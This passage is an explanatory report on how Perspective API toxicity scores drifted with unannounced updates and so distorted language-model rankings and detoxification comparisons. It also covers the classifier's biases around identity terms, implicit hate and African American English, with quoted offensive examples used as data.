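Small changes had large effects on the ranking because many models were almost tied. Text-curie-001 climbed 12 places on a difference of 0.017, which is about the size of the sampling error. If HELM's sample has the same share of toxic prompts as the full dataset, HELM calculates this toxic fraction from about 220 prompts, or 1,100 continuations. For a model with a true rate of 10%, that gives a margin of error of about ±0.018, even if the continuations are independent. The rescoring shows that drift can reorder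 the middle of the table, but a different sample of prompts might have reordered it too.

The least toxic models were more stable. Those from Cohere, which employed the study's authors, stayed in the top ten on every metric. Scores for the most recently added models didn't change, as one would expect if the API had not been updated since HELM scored them.

### New methods and inherited scores

Drift can do more harm in research on detoxification, which aims to make a language model's output less toxic. Researchers who propose a detoxification method have to compare it with earlier ones, and the easiest way is to copy the scores from earlier papers. The usual test has 10,000 non-toxic prompts with 25 continuations each. At one request per second, scoring those 250,000 continuations takes almost three days per method, plus the time needed to get someone else's code running.

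*Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) presented UDDIA, a method that adjusts a small part of GPT-2's parameters during generation to make toxic continuations less likely. The researchers measured UDDIA's toxicity themselves but took the other methods' scores from a 2021 paper by Alisa Liu and colleagues, who had developed a competing method, DExperts. Yang and colleagues disclosed this reuse, which was common practice.

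Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's continuations months after the paper was published, and expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236 on identical text. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large change.

Later that year, the same team compared the main methods under one version of the API. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *Goodtriever*, rescored stored continuations for four of them and ran DExperts again from scratch. The table sets their results beside the figures that Yang and colleagues published:

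| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, published | Expected maximum toxicity, 2023 | Toxicity probability, published | Toxicity probability, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unmodified | 0.527 | 0.39 | 0.520 | 0.25 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.38 | 0.518 | 0.24 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.27 | 0.360 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.24 | 0.217 | 0.06 |
| UDDIA | 0.332 | 0.24 | 0.172 | 0.04 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.21 (new run) | 0.128 | 0.02 (new run) |

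(DAPT is GPT-2 with further training on non-toxic text. GeDi and DExperts use additional language models to steer GPT-2's choice of each token.)

In the first row, unmodified GPT-2 Large scores 0.39 on the 2023 API. A new detoxification method that left the model unchanged would therefore appear to beat both PPLM (0.520) and DAPT (0.428) if it were compared with their published scores.

Goodtriever, the new method in the 2023 paper, would have benefited in the same way. It looks up similar passages in one collection of toxic text and another of non-toxic text, and uses them to adjust the probability of each next token. Applied to GPT-2 Large, it has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.22. That is 0.09 lower than the inherited score for DExperts, which would have been enough to claim a large advance, but 0.01 higher than the score from the new run. A version built on the smaller GPT-2 Small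 beats DExperts by only 0.01, and its text is slightly less fluent. Pozzobon and colleagues report that narrow lead, and otherwise describe Goodtriever as competitive on toxicity and much faster.

UDDIA's published expected maximum toxicity was 0.031 lower than GeDi's, but the two tie at 0.24 when the same version of the API scores both. UDDIA still has a lower toxicity probability, 0.04 against GeDi's 0.06, so the rescoring doesn't show that the two methods are equally good.

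It's less clear how much of UDDIA's original lead came from being scored later. Pozzobon and colleagues compared the methods' relative positions on a scale where DExperts is 0 and unmodified GPT-2 is 1. UDDIA rose by 0.11 on this scale after rescoring, as one would expect if its published score came from a newer version of the classifier that gave lower scores than the version used for the other methods. But DAPT fell by 0.15, even though Yang and colleagues took its score from the same paper as the DExperts and GPT-2 scores. An update can evidently affect one method's text more than another's, which may also explain some of UDDIA's change.

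Yang and colleagues make their strongest claim for a variant of UDDIA that also reduces social bias. They conclude that it outperforms every baseline. Its expected maximum toxicity was 0.265, compared with 0.314 for DExperts, the best baseline. UDDIA's shift of 0.11 on the normalised scale corresponds to about 0.023 in published scores. If the variant shifted by the same amount, it would keep about half of its lead over DExperts. The variant may well outperform every baseline, but the published comparison doesn't establish that.

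Yang and colleagues also had people rate output from the standard version of UDDIA, and drift in the API can't affect those ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is most toxic, the raters gave UDDIA an average of 1.20, DExperts 1.25 and unmodified GPT-2 1.66. These results support the claim that UDDIA reduces toxicity, though only by about as much as DExperts does.

Readers can't correct an inherited score by multiplying it by a fixed factor, because the scores of different models changed by different amounts. Between the two versions, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity fell by 26%, while DAPT's fell by 37%. Percentage improvements also depend on the version. DAPT reduced GPT-2's toxicity probability by 31% according to the published scores, but by 64% according to the 2023 scores.

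All five detoxification methods still score below unmodified GPT-2, although PPLM only barely does, as in the published results. Large differences between methods scored at the same time are much more trustworthy than small differences between scores from different years.

### Whether the updates were corrections

Many of Jigsaw's changes do look like improvements. One prompt in RealToxicityPrompts reads "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club". The 2020 classifier mistakenly scored it 0.87, and the 2023 classifier scored it 0.01. "Semen" is the Indonesian word for cement, and the club takes its name from a cement company.

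The nine other prompts with the largest falls in score don't look toxic either. They include the start of a sentence about arthropods (0.84 to 0.11), a question about developing an internet-connected product (0.78 to 0.02) and a mention of an Indian politician's mother (0.84 to 0.01). The largest rises also look like corrections. Most of those prompts contain misspelled or compound swear words, which the old classifier had missed. One of them rose from 0.11 to 0.89.

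If these examples are typical, the 2020 figures overstated toxicity, and the lower ones are closer to the truth. Moderators want the most accurate scores available and have little reason to care whether a comment would have received the same score three years earlier. Hartmann and colleagues criticise Jigsaw for retraining without telling users, but accept that it had good reason to retrain because slurs and coded language change.

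The examples probably aren't typical, though, because Pozzobon and colleagues selected the prompts whose scores changed the most, and obvious mistakes are likely to be common among these. About 10,000 prompts lost their toxic label, and nobody has checked how many of those labels were wrong. Words such as "black", "white" and "sex" were prominent among the relabelled prompts, which raises the separate question of how the classifier treats the names of social groups.

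Even if every change had been a correction, old and new scores would still not be comparable. Suppose that 10% of a model's continuations are toxic, and that the old classifier flags all of these plus another 10% of continuations by mistake, so the model's measured toxic fraction is 20%. An update then removes all the false alarms. A second model that also writes toxic text 10% of the time will have a measured toxic fraction of 10% on the new version, and will appear half as toxic as the first even though the two are equally toxic. The more errors an update corrects, the larger this false difference can be.

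Jigsaw could have served both groups by giving each model a version number and keeping the old ones available for research. The old models would have needed maintenance, and keeping a faulty classifier online has risks. With version numbers alone, as in ORES, researchers would still have known when to stop comparing scores.

### When the scores changed

Jigsaw's researchers date only one change of model, the December 2021 launch of the transformer, which did not include English. Nobody outside Jigsaw has dated the updates that changed the English scores, but the rescoring gives some clues.

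HELM went public in November 2022 with 30 models and had 37 by the time of the rescoring. The toxic fraction stayed the same for 24 of the 37, so it must have stayed the same for at least 17 of the original 30. The classifier had therefore nearly reached its April 2023 behaviour by the time HELM scored those models. But UDDIA's scores, from a paper dated October 2022, fell by more than a quarter when rescored. The simplest explanation is that a large update came after Yang and colleagues scored UDDIA's text and before HELM scored most of its models, probably in 2022. This is an inference from publication dates, because neither team gives exact scoring dates.

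The corrected mistakes also make it seem likely that Jigsaw had moved English to the byte-based transformer by February 2023. The 2020 network did badly on words that would have been rare in its training data, including harmless technical terms and foreign names as well as unusual spellings of swear words. The transformer can recognise parts of unfamiliar words, so it should make fewer mistakes of both kinds. But retraining the old network on more text could have corrected some of the same mistakes, and Jigsaw has not confirmed the date.

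There is little evidence about later changes. *Get more for less* (2024), a paper on selecting training data, reports that rescoring some example prompts from RealToxicityPrompts in September 2023 produced "significant discrepancies" from the published scores. This confirms that the original scores were out of date, but it doesn't show whether the API changed after February 2023, because the published scores date from 2020. Measuring later drift would require comparing new scores with those from 2023. Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 score archive could supply the new scores, but they leave measuring drift to future work.

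Using a second classifier can't show what an earlier version of Perspective API would have returned. *Get more for less* also used OpenAI's Moderation API, and on 10,000 texts the correlation between the two services' toxicity scores was only 0.60. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name ending in "latest", and that the model behind this name may also change.

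### Control sets and rescoring

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a control set for benchmarks that keep adding models, such as HELM. This is a fixed collection of texts that the maintainers score again whenever they add a model. If the control set's toxicity metrics have changed, the maintainers should rescore the continuations of every earlier model before publishing a new ranking. If access restrictions prevent them from rescoring a model, they should mark its result as outdated or remove it.

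The control texts stay the same, so their scores can change only if the classifier does, whereas a new model's score also depends on the model's behaviour. At one request per second, rescoring 1,000 control texts takes about 17 minutes, while rescoring five continuations of each of 1,000 prompts for 37 models takes more than two days.

Maintainers should compare the scores text by text as well as on average, because an update could raise some texts' scores and lower others', reordering the models without changing the average. The control set should also contain text from several language models, since the updates affected DAPT's continuations differently from GPT-2's. A set of only human comments could miss changes that affect model-generated text, and a set of very mild text might contain nothing close enough to the cut-off to cross it.

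A control set shows that scores have drifted, but researchers need the original text to find out what an old result would be under the new version. Pozzobon and colleagues could do their study only because other teams had released their continuations or, in UDDIA's case, shared them on request. They advise researchers to rescore released continuations whenever they compare a new method with an old one, and to assume that scores are outdated if the text that was scored isn't available.

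Cohere Labs also released its own data in the *black-box-api-challenges* repository, which has folders for RealToxicityPrompts, HELM, DExperts and UDDIA. With these files, a reader can check the 2023 results without using the API.

To check whether a published comparison uses scores copied from an earlier paper, readers can first look for words such as "inherited", "reported in" or "taken from" near the table of results. If the paper doesn't say where its baseline scores come from, readers may be able to tell by comparing them with scores in earlier papers. For example, Yang and colleagues inherited figures for GPT-2 Large on the 10,000 non-toxic prompts of 52.7% for expected maximum toxicity and 52.0% for toxicity probability. A later paper that prints exactly the same pair next to a new method has almost certainly copied them.

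The known updates mostly lowered scores, so an inherited baseline usually favours the newer method. If a new method beats an inherited score by a few hundredths, the change in classifier version could account for the whole difference. If it scores worse than the baseline despite this advantage, it would probably do even worse if both were scored with the same version.

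## Scores for text that names social groups

In August 2017, Perspective API gave the sentence "I am a man" a toxicity score of 0.20 and "I am a gay black woman" a score of 0.87. Jiang and Vosoughi (2020), in *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, list these scores with a dozen others for similar sentences. If the scores of harmless sentences can differ this much, a language model's toxicity score depends partly on how often it mentions certain groups, regardless of what it says about them.

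### How "gay" became a sign of toxicity

Jigsaw researchers traced the problem to the training data. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues counted how often 51 identity terms (words that name a social group) appeared in 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia talk pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

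In the team's test set, which came from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, a comment containing "gay" had a 3% × 9.6% / 0.5%, or about 58%, chance of being toxic. The last column of this table repeats the calculation for other terms:

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Implied chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
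|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |

A model trained to predict raters' toxicity labels makes fewer errors if it raises the score of any comment containing "gay". It would have learned this even if the raters had labelled every comment correctly, because its training data had too few harmless uses of the word for it to learn that the rest of the sentence matters.

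### Jigsaw's remedy

Dixon and colleagues measured the problem by inserting each identity term into sentence templates. They generated 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, such as "I hate all X", and half harmless whatever X is, such as "I am a X person, ask me anything".

A classifier's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags. If the classifier treats all terms alike, the rate for each term t will equal the rate for the whole set. The team added up the gaps:

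Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|.

They did the same for false negatives, the toxic texts that the classifier misses.

To fix this, they added harmless text containing the affected terms until text containing each term was about as toxic, on average, as the whole dataset. The added text was 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were non-toxic; raters checked 1,000 passages and agreed for 99.5% of them. Toxic comments tend to be short, so they balanced the data separately for each range of comment lengths. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages added.

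The sum of the false positive gaps fell 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. It rose slightly in the control, so the drop depended on which passages were added, not just on the amount of data. The sum of the false negative gaps fell from 36.73 to 30.73. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed (AUC went from 0.960 to 0.959).

The sums probably cover all ten training runs of each model, because 51 gaps of at most 1 can't add up to 74. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10.

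This fix took little effort, but it left most of the gap in place. The models were research models, not the live API, and the method only helps with terms that someone thought to list.

### Measuring the bias without a cut-off

False positive rates depend on the cut-off, so Dixon and colleagues also proposed pinned AUC, a measure that does not. Jigsaw's research page points to a follow-up paper on the limitations of pinned AUC, one of which is that its value changes with the share of toxic comments about each group. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) replaced pinned AUC with five measures.

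Suppose that a classifier gives eight comments these scores:

| | Non-toxic | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Comments about gay people | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| Other comments | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.7 |

*Subgroup AUC* is the AUC computed only on the comments about gay people. Both toxic comments score higher than both non-toxic ones, so all four pairs are in the right order and the subgroup AUC is 1.

*BPSN AUC* ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic comments from the rest of the data with non-toxic comments about the group. Here, the toxic comment at 0.5 scores below the non-toxic one at 0.6, so three of the four pairs are in the right order and the value is 0.75. A low value means non-toxic comments about the group will often be wrongly flagged as toxic.

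*BNSP AUC* compares non-toxic comments from the rest of the data with toxic comments about the group. It is 1 here, and a low value would mean the classifier tends to miss abuse of the group.

The two *average equality gaps* each compare comments with the same label, toxic or non-toxic. The negative gap is the chance that a random non-toxic comment about the group scores higher than a random non-toxic comment from the rest, minus one half. Both non-toxic comments about gay people score higher than both other non-toxic comments, so the gap is 0.5, the maximum. The positive gap is the same measure for toxic comments and is also 0.5.

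In this example, any cut-off between 0.6 and 0.8 would perfectly separate toxic from non-toxic comments about gay people, and any cut-off between 0.2 and 0.5 would do so for the other comments. No single cut-off works for both, a problem that subgroup AUC alone would not have shown.

Borkan and colleagues applied these measures to the first public version of the API's toxicity model and to the latest one at the time, which Jigsaw had trained with the remedy above. Unusually, the paper gives version numbers, TOXICITY@1 and TOXICITY@6. These are some of the results on the template sentences:

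| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Negative gap, version 1 | Negative gap, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

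In version 1, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" received a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about another group more often than not. Version 6 mostly corrected this, but a harmless sentence with "gay" still had a 97% chance of outscoring a harmless sentence with another term. The negative gap, which is the amount by which that chance exceeds 50%, was therefore 0.47 for "gay", barely changed from version 1. The gap grew for "bisexual", "queer" and "black".

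The high scores for "bisexual" are surprising, because most uses of the word were harmless in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues counted. The network may have given "bisexual" a vector similar to that of "gay" and so treated the two words alike. The API's full training data may also have contained more abusive text containing the word.

Moderators who act only on high scores may not care about an upward shift that leaves harmless text below their cut-off. The shift matters more when evaluating language models, because expected maximum toxicity averages scores and can rise even if no harmless continuation crosses 0.5. The equality gap can't show the size of this effect because it measures only how consistently the scores are higher.

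Borkan and colleagues also used 1.8 million real comments. Crowd workers marked the groups mentioned in 450,000 of them, including mentions that used no listed term, such as "same-sex marriage". About 28% of the comments that mentioned homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Version 6 did better than version 1 on comments under 100 characters, for which Jigsaw had added the most harmless text. Results across comments of all lengths changed little, but the bias there had been smaller to begin with. Scores for short comments about Black and Asian people didn't improve, and Jigsaw had not added harmless text for those groups.

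A 20-token continuation is usually under 100 characters, so RealToxicityPrompts results fall in the length range where the bias was worst and the repair worked best.

### Later tests of simple sentences

Jiang and Vosoughi queried the API again in 2020. They report clear improvements on the sentences from 2017 but describe the results overall as still very similar to the old ones. They don't print the new scores for those sentences, so readers can't tell how much any of them fell. (Their 2017 table also lists "I am a gay white woman" twice, with scores of 0.78 and 0.80, so at least one row contains a mistake.)

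In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020), Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google found a similar pattern for disability. "I am a person" scored 0.08 and "I am a tall person" 0.03, but "I am a blind person" scored 0.39, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. They don't date these queries, but they used a Google sentiment classifier in May 2019, so the toxicity scores probably come from around then, well after Jigsaw had published its remedy.

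In a more realistic test, researchers replaced "he" or "she" in 1,000 Reddit sentences with each of 56 phrases for people with and without disabilities, and recorded the change in score. Phrases that disability organisations recommend, such as "a person with dyslexia", raised the score by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.057 for phrases they advise against.

The small averages are reassuring. Describing oneself as deaf instead of just as a person added 0.36 to the score in the short sentences, but the recommended phrases for deaf people added only about 0.03 in the Reddit sentences. A longer sentence gives the classifier other words to base its score on. Some of the increase for discouraged phrases is also appropriate, since the list includes insults such as "a retarded person" as well as mild expressions such as "the disabled".

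But large changes in a few sentences' scores can barely affect an average, and toxicity probability depends on the highest-scoring continuation of each prompt. People also often describe themselves briefly in the kind of text that language models learn to imitate.

Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that the topics people discuss alongside disability contribute to the problem. Of 4,889 Civil Comments posts that mentioned mental illness, 21% were toxic. Words such as "homeless", "guns" and "drugs" were much more common in these posts than in others, even after the researchers balanced the numbers of toxic and non-toxic posts. Adding harmless sentences that contain identity terms might not fully remove the association between those terms and toxicity if these topics also contribute to it.

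### Reclaimed slurs and counter-speech

Balancing identity terms also doesn't help when members of a group use hostile words in a friendly way. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, draw on research into "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that some LGBTQ people exchange, which help them cope with hostility. They argue that software that ignores this purpose could harm the people it is meant to protect.

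Their paper gives as examples ten harmless tweets that the API wrongly flagged and ten hateful but politely worded tweets that it missed. *Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators*, a web page about a later test of several toxicity models on these 20 tweets, reports some improvement but describes the set as still challenging.

Some improvement was almost inevitable, because when a set contains only tweets that the classifier got wrong, changing the classifier can't make its results on that set worse. The 20 tweets illustrate the errors well, but they can't show how common the errors were or how much less common they have become.

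HateCheck, a test suite that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, separately tests how a classifier handles particular uses of language, such as negated hate, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, in which someone objects to hate and may quote it. According to the summary of results in *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), Perspective API had fewer weaknesses than the freely available models in the test but still did badly on all three. It sometimes over-flagged text about specific groups but showed no systematic bias against any of them.

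This last result is compatible with that of Dias Oliva and colleagues, because a classifier could treat the names of all groups alike and still misjudge how members of one group talk to each other.

Counter-speech is probably the more important case for language models. An assistant that answers a racist prompt by quoting the claim and explaining why it is wrong may get a higher toxicity score than one that changes the subject.

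### What the relabelled prompts show

Pozzobon and colleagues use a word cloud to show that "black", "white" and "sex" were prominent among the prompts that had lost their toxic label by 2023. They describe the shift as significant for prompts with these words, but this evidence does not establish that the classifier had become less biased.

The word cloud shows which words were common in the relabelled prompts, but not whether those words made relabelling more likely. Nearly half of all toxic prompts lost their label in the update. Suppose 1,000 toxic prompts contained "black" and 460 of these lost their label, the same proportion as for toxic prompts in general. "Black" would still be prominent in the word cloud, even though it hadn't made relabelling more likely.

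A proper test would take the prompts originally labelled toxic and compare the share that lost the label among those containing "black" with the share among the rest. If the shares were, for example, 70% for prompts with "black" and 45% for the others, the update would have affected prompts with the word disproportionately. People would then need to read a sample of the relabelled prompts, because some may really have been racist. Readers can do both with the files Cohere Labs released.

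The word cloud is weak evidence that the bias shrank, because "sex" has many uses that don't name a group. It does fit Jigsaw's stated efforts to reduce bias in its newer multilingual model.

### Hate that the classifier misses

Perspective API also makes the opposite error, giving hateful text a low score because it contains no swear words. When Jiang and Vosoughi queried it in 2020, a tweet calling immigrants "illegals" and "INVADERS" scored 0.47, and another that used a racist slur for a Black congresswoman scored 0.34. A cheerful tweet telling people to stay at home scored 0.95 because it contained a swear word. Jiang and Vosoughi suggest that profanity dominated the scores because it is much more common than attacks on identity, both online generally and in Jigsaw's training data.

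*Lost in Moderation* measures this on a larger scale. From March to July 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues ran Perspective API and four other commercial services on four datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful texts. They queried the services in two rounds and got consistent results. For Perspective API, they report:

| Dataset | Type of text | Non-hateful texts flagged | Hateful texts missed | AUC |
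|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | mostly implicit, machine-generated | 1.2% | 75.4% | 0.83 |
| SBIC | implicit, written by people | 21.8% | 55% | 0.74 |
| HateXplain | explicit, short | 42.3% | 20.6% | 0.70 |
| Civil Comments | explicit, longer | 3.3% | 20.9% | 0.97 |

Implicit hate relies on stereotypes, irony or coded language. One text in the ToxiGen dataset claims that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin, without naming a race or using a slur. Perspective API missed three-quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, more than any other service tested, while Amazon's service missed 52%.

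*Lost in Moderation* advises caution about ToxiGen because part of it is synthetic. For judging language models, the synthetic text is partly an advantage because it resembles what the API has to score. But ToxiGen also includes text designed to be hard for classifiers, so the API would probably miss a smaller share of the hate in a model's ordinary output than it misses in ToxiGen.

The AUC of 0.83 shows that the API usually ranked ToxiGen's hateful texts above its harmless ones. Many of the hateful texts scored too low to be flagged, so a lower cut-off would have caught more of them but also flagged more harmless ones. When more than one attribute fitted the dataset, the team used the highest score. If TOXICITY was one of these attributes, using it alone would have missed at least as many hateful texts at the same cut-off.

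The false alarms on HateXplain and SBIC are harder to interpret because Jigsaw's definition of toxicity includes posts that are rude but not hateful. Some of the 42.3% may therefore be correct toxicity labels that disagree with the dataset's hate labels.

Performance also varied between groups. The audit compared them using pinned AUC, whose flaw matters less here because the team balanced hateful and non-hateful texts within each group. On ToxiGen, the API's pinned AUC was 90% for texts about women, 75% for Black people, 73% for LGBTQIA+ people and 72% for Latinx people. On Civil Comments, it was 98% for texts about Latinx people, so the results from one dataset can't be taken as a general ranking of groups.

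Another experiment, in July and August 2024, estimated how much each word contributed to the scores. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues conclude that the commercial services still often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate. Hartmann and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that outsiders can measure such patterns but can't trace them to their source, because Jigsaw disclosed too little about its data and annotators.

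### What both errors do to a model's score

Suppose that two models each write toxic text in 1% of their continuations, and that the API catches all of it. Model A also writes harmlessly about gay people in 10% of its continuations and model B in 2%. If the API wrongly flags one in five of these harmless continuations and makes no other mistakes, the models get these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
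|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations | 1% | 1% |
| Harmless continuations about gay people | 10% | 2% |
| False alarms | 2% | 0.4% |
| Measured toxic fraction | 3% | 1.4% |
| Toxicity probability, 25 continuations | 0.53 | 0.30 |

(The last row assumes that all prompts are alike and that continuations are independent.)

Model A seems about twice as toxic as model B, although the two are equally abusive. If A and B were the same model before and after safety training, the developer could report a large improvement even though the model had only learned to avoid mentioning these groups. Filtering training data with Perspective API could have the same effect, because the filter also removes harmless text about them.

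Missed hate can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose 4% of model C's continuations contain implicit hate and the API misses three-quarters of them, while 2% of model D's continuations contain open insults and the API detects them all. C's measured toxic fraction is then 1% and D's is 2%, so C ranks as less toxic even though it produces abuse twice as often.

These examples illustrate how the errors work but don't estimate their size for any real model. The effect of false alarms depends heavily on the assumed rate of one in five. The API's rate on SBIC is close to that, but its rate on ToxiGen's harmless texts was only 1.2%. At 1.2%, model A's toxic fraction would be 1.12% and model B's 1.02%, a difference too small to matter in most studies.

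The audit's ToxiGen results probably overstate the API's accuracy, because the overall figures include only texts on which all the human annotators agreed. Still, they suggest that by 2024 false alarms on plain, harmless statements about social groups had become a minor problem, at least in text written by a language model. The template results suggest that these false alarms were a much more serious problem in the API's early years. For recent scores, the API's failure to detect implicit hate is probably the greater concern, especially in text from instruction-tuned models that rarely swear.

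If a paper's continuations are available, readers can check for both errors. They can search for identity terms and calculate the toxic fraction separately for continuations with and without them. If two models differ mainly because one mentions social groups more often, the overall comparison is weak evidence about abuse. It also helps to read a sample of low-scoring continuations that mention a group, to look for implicit hate that the API missed. A search for listed terms won't find hate that never names its target.

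## Scores for African American English

Perspective API can give harmless text a high toxicity score because of its dialect, even if the text names no social group. Researchers have studied this most closely for African American English (AAE), a set of English varieties with their own grammar and pronunciation, spoken mostly by African Americans. People also write AAE online, often with spellings that match the pronunciation, such as "ova" for "over" and "iont" for "I don't".

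Some ordinary AAE expressions contain words that would be rude elsewhere. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) scored this sentence and a greeting that uses a reclaimed form of the n-word, along with general American English equivalents of both. The AAE versions scored 90% and 95%, while the equivalents scored 6% and 7%.

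These four scores show that the error can be very large, but not how often it occurs or how much it changes a language model's average toxicity score. To find that out, researchers have to identify AAE in large collections of text, and the usual tool has weaknesses that affect most of the evidence.

### How researchers detect AAE

Most of these studies use a detector that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor published in 2016. They matched about 60 million tweets with known locations to US census data on race and ethnicity in those places. They then used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words by the texts they appear in, to identify words typical of tweets from areas with different populations. The detector uses only the words in a new text to estimate how likely it is to be AAE, white-aligned English or one of two other categories. Researchers usually count a tweet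 as AAE if the estimated probability of AAE exceeds 80%.

The detector predicts a writer's race poorly. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between its AAE probability and whether Twitter users said they were African American. Some mismatch is expected, because many African Americans write AAE only in some contexts or never, and some other people also write it.

A dialect detector that looks only at words will probably miss "She be working", because the grammar is African American English but the words are common in every kind of English. The detector was trained on tweets, so it may also be less reliable on news articles or text from a language model.

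The most serious problem for studies of toxicity is that some words that indicate AAE also raise toxicity scores. Sap and colleagues give "ass" and a reclaimed slur as examples. One such word can make a text look both more like AAE and more toxic, so the two correlate even if the classifier scores the rest of the dialect fairly.

### AAE tweets and Perspective API

Sap and colleagues tested the API itself in December 2018. They scored all the tweets in two datasets that other researchers had built for studying abuse, and random tweets from two general collections. They then calculated how strongly the scores correlated with the estimated dialect or, in one collection, with the race that users had reported:

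| Tweets | Correlation with AAE or African American authors | Correlation with white-aligned English or white authors |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse dataset, 25,000 tweets | 0.31 | −0.32 |
| Abuse dataset, 100,000 tweets | 0.45 | −0.34 |
| Random tweets, estimated dialect | 0.06 | −0.10 |
| Random tweets, self-reported race | 0.04 | −0.05 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant, but those in the abuse datasets are at least three times as strong as those in the random tweets. The way researchers collected the data probably explains much of the difference. The creators of the smaller abuse dataset searched Twitter for terms from an online list of hate speech, which also includes words whose main meaning is harmless, such as "bird" and "yankees". The search may have found AAE tweets that contained slurs and white-aligned tweets about birds and baseball.

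The association is weak in the random tweets, which are a better guide to ordinary text. It also doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, because nobody checked whether the high-scoring tweets were harmless. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and they acknowledge that testing this would require a deep understanding of how different communities use profanity.

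Jiang and Vosoughi (2020) add a little support. They scored tweets from different demographic groups and report that tweets with slang and other features of African American English received higher scores. The tweets also differed in other ways, so this result has the same limitation and doesn't show that the dialect itself raised the scores.

### Academic classifiers and their annotators

The best-known result from Sap and colleagues, that AAE tweets are up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive, is not about Perspective API. It comes from classifiers that the team trained on the two abuse datasets. These classifiers often flagged tweets that the datasets' own annotators had considered harmless:

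| Training data and label | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Harmless white-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset, "offensive" | 46% | 9% |
| Larger dataset, "abusive" | 26% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on AAE tweets (94%) than on white-aligned ones (88%), probably because annotators had labelled most of the dataset's AAE tweets offensive. A classifier that flagged nearly all of them would usually match the labels. High overall accuracy can therefore hide a high rate of false alarms for one dialect.

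In a random sample of tweets, both classifiers labeled tweets in African American English as offensive or abusive about twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English. Comparing users by self-reported race instead gave a ratio of about 1.5.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) also studied academic datasets. Gehman and colleagues cite it when discussing bias in Perspective API and similar systems, but its evidence is about the datasets it tested, not the API.

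Sap and colleagues suspected that the annotators were part of the problem, since they saw tweets without knowing who had written them. To test this, the team asked crowd workers to rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. For AAE tweets, the shares of "yes" answers were:

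| What workers saw | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly reduced their ratings of whether it offended them personally.

The result shows that labels depend on what annotators know, but not that the lower ratings are correct. The instructions in the dialect and race conditions also told workers that certain words, including the reclaimed slur, are usually less toxic or even harmless when Black speakers use them. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have changed their answers because of that hint or to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three-quarters of the workers were white.

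Jigsaw's crowd workers also rated comments out of context, so the same mechanism could have affected Perspective API's training labels, although this experiment used different texts and instructions.

### AAE in RealToxicityPrompts

The pattern also appears in the benchmark that supplies most toxicity figures for language models. In an appendix to their paper, Gehman and colleagues ran the dialect detector on the RealToxicityPrompts material and on text that three models had written without a prompt. They report these correlations between toxicity score and the probability of AAE:

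| Text | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.16 |
| Human-written continuations | 0.21 |
| GPT-1, unprompted | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, unprompted | 0.15 |
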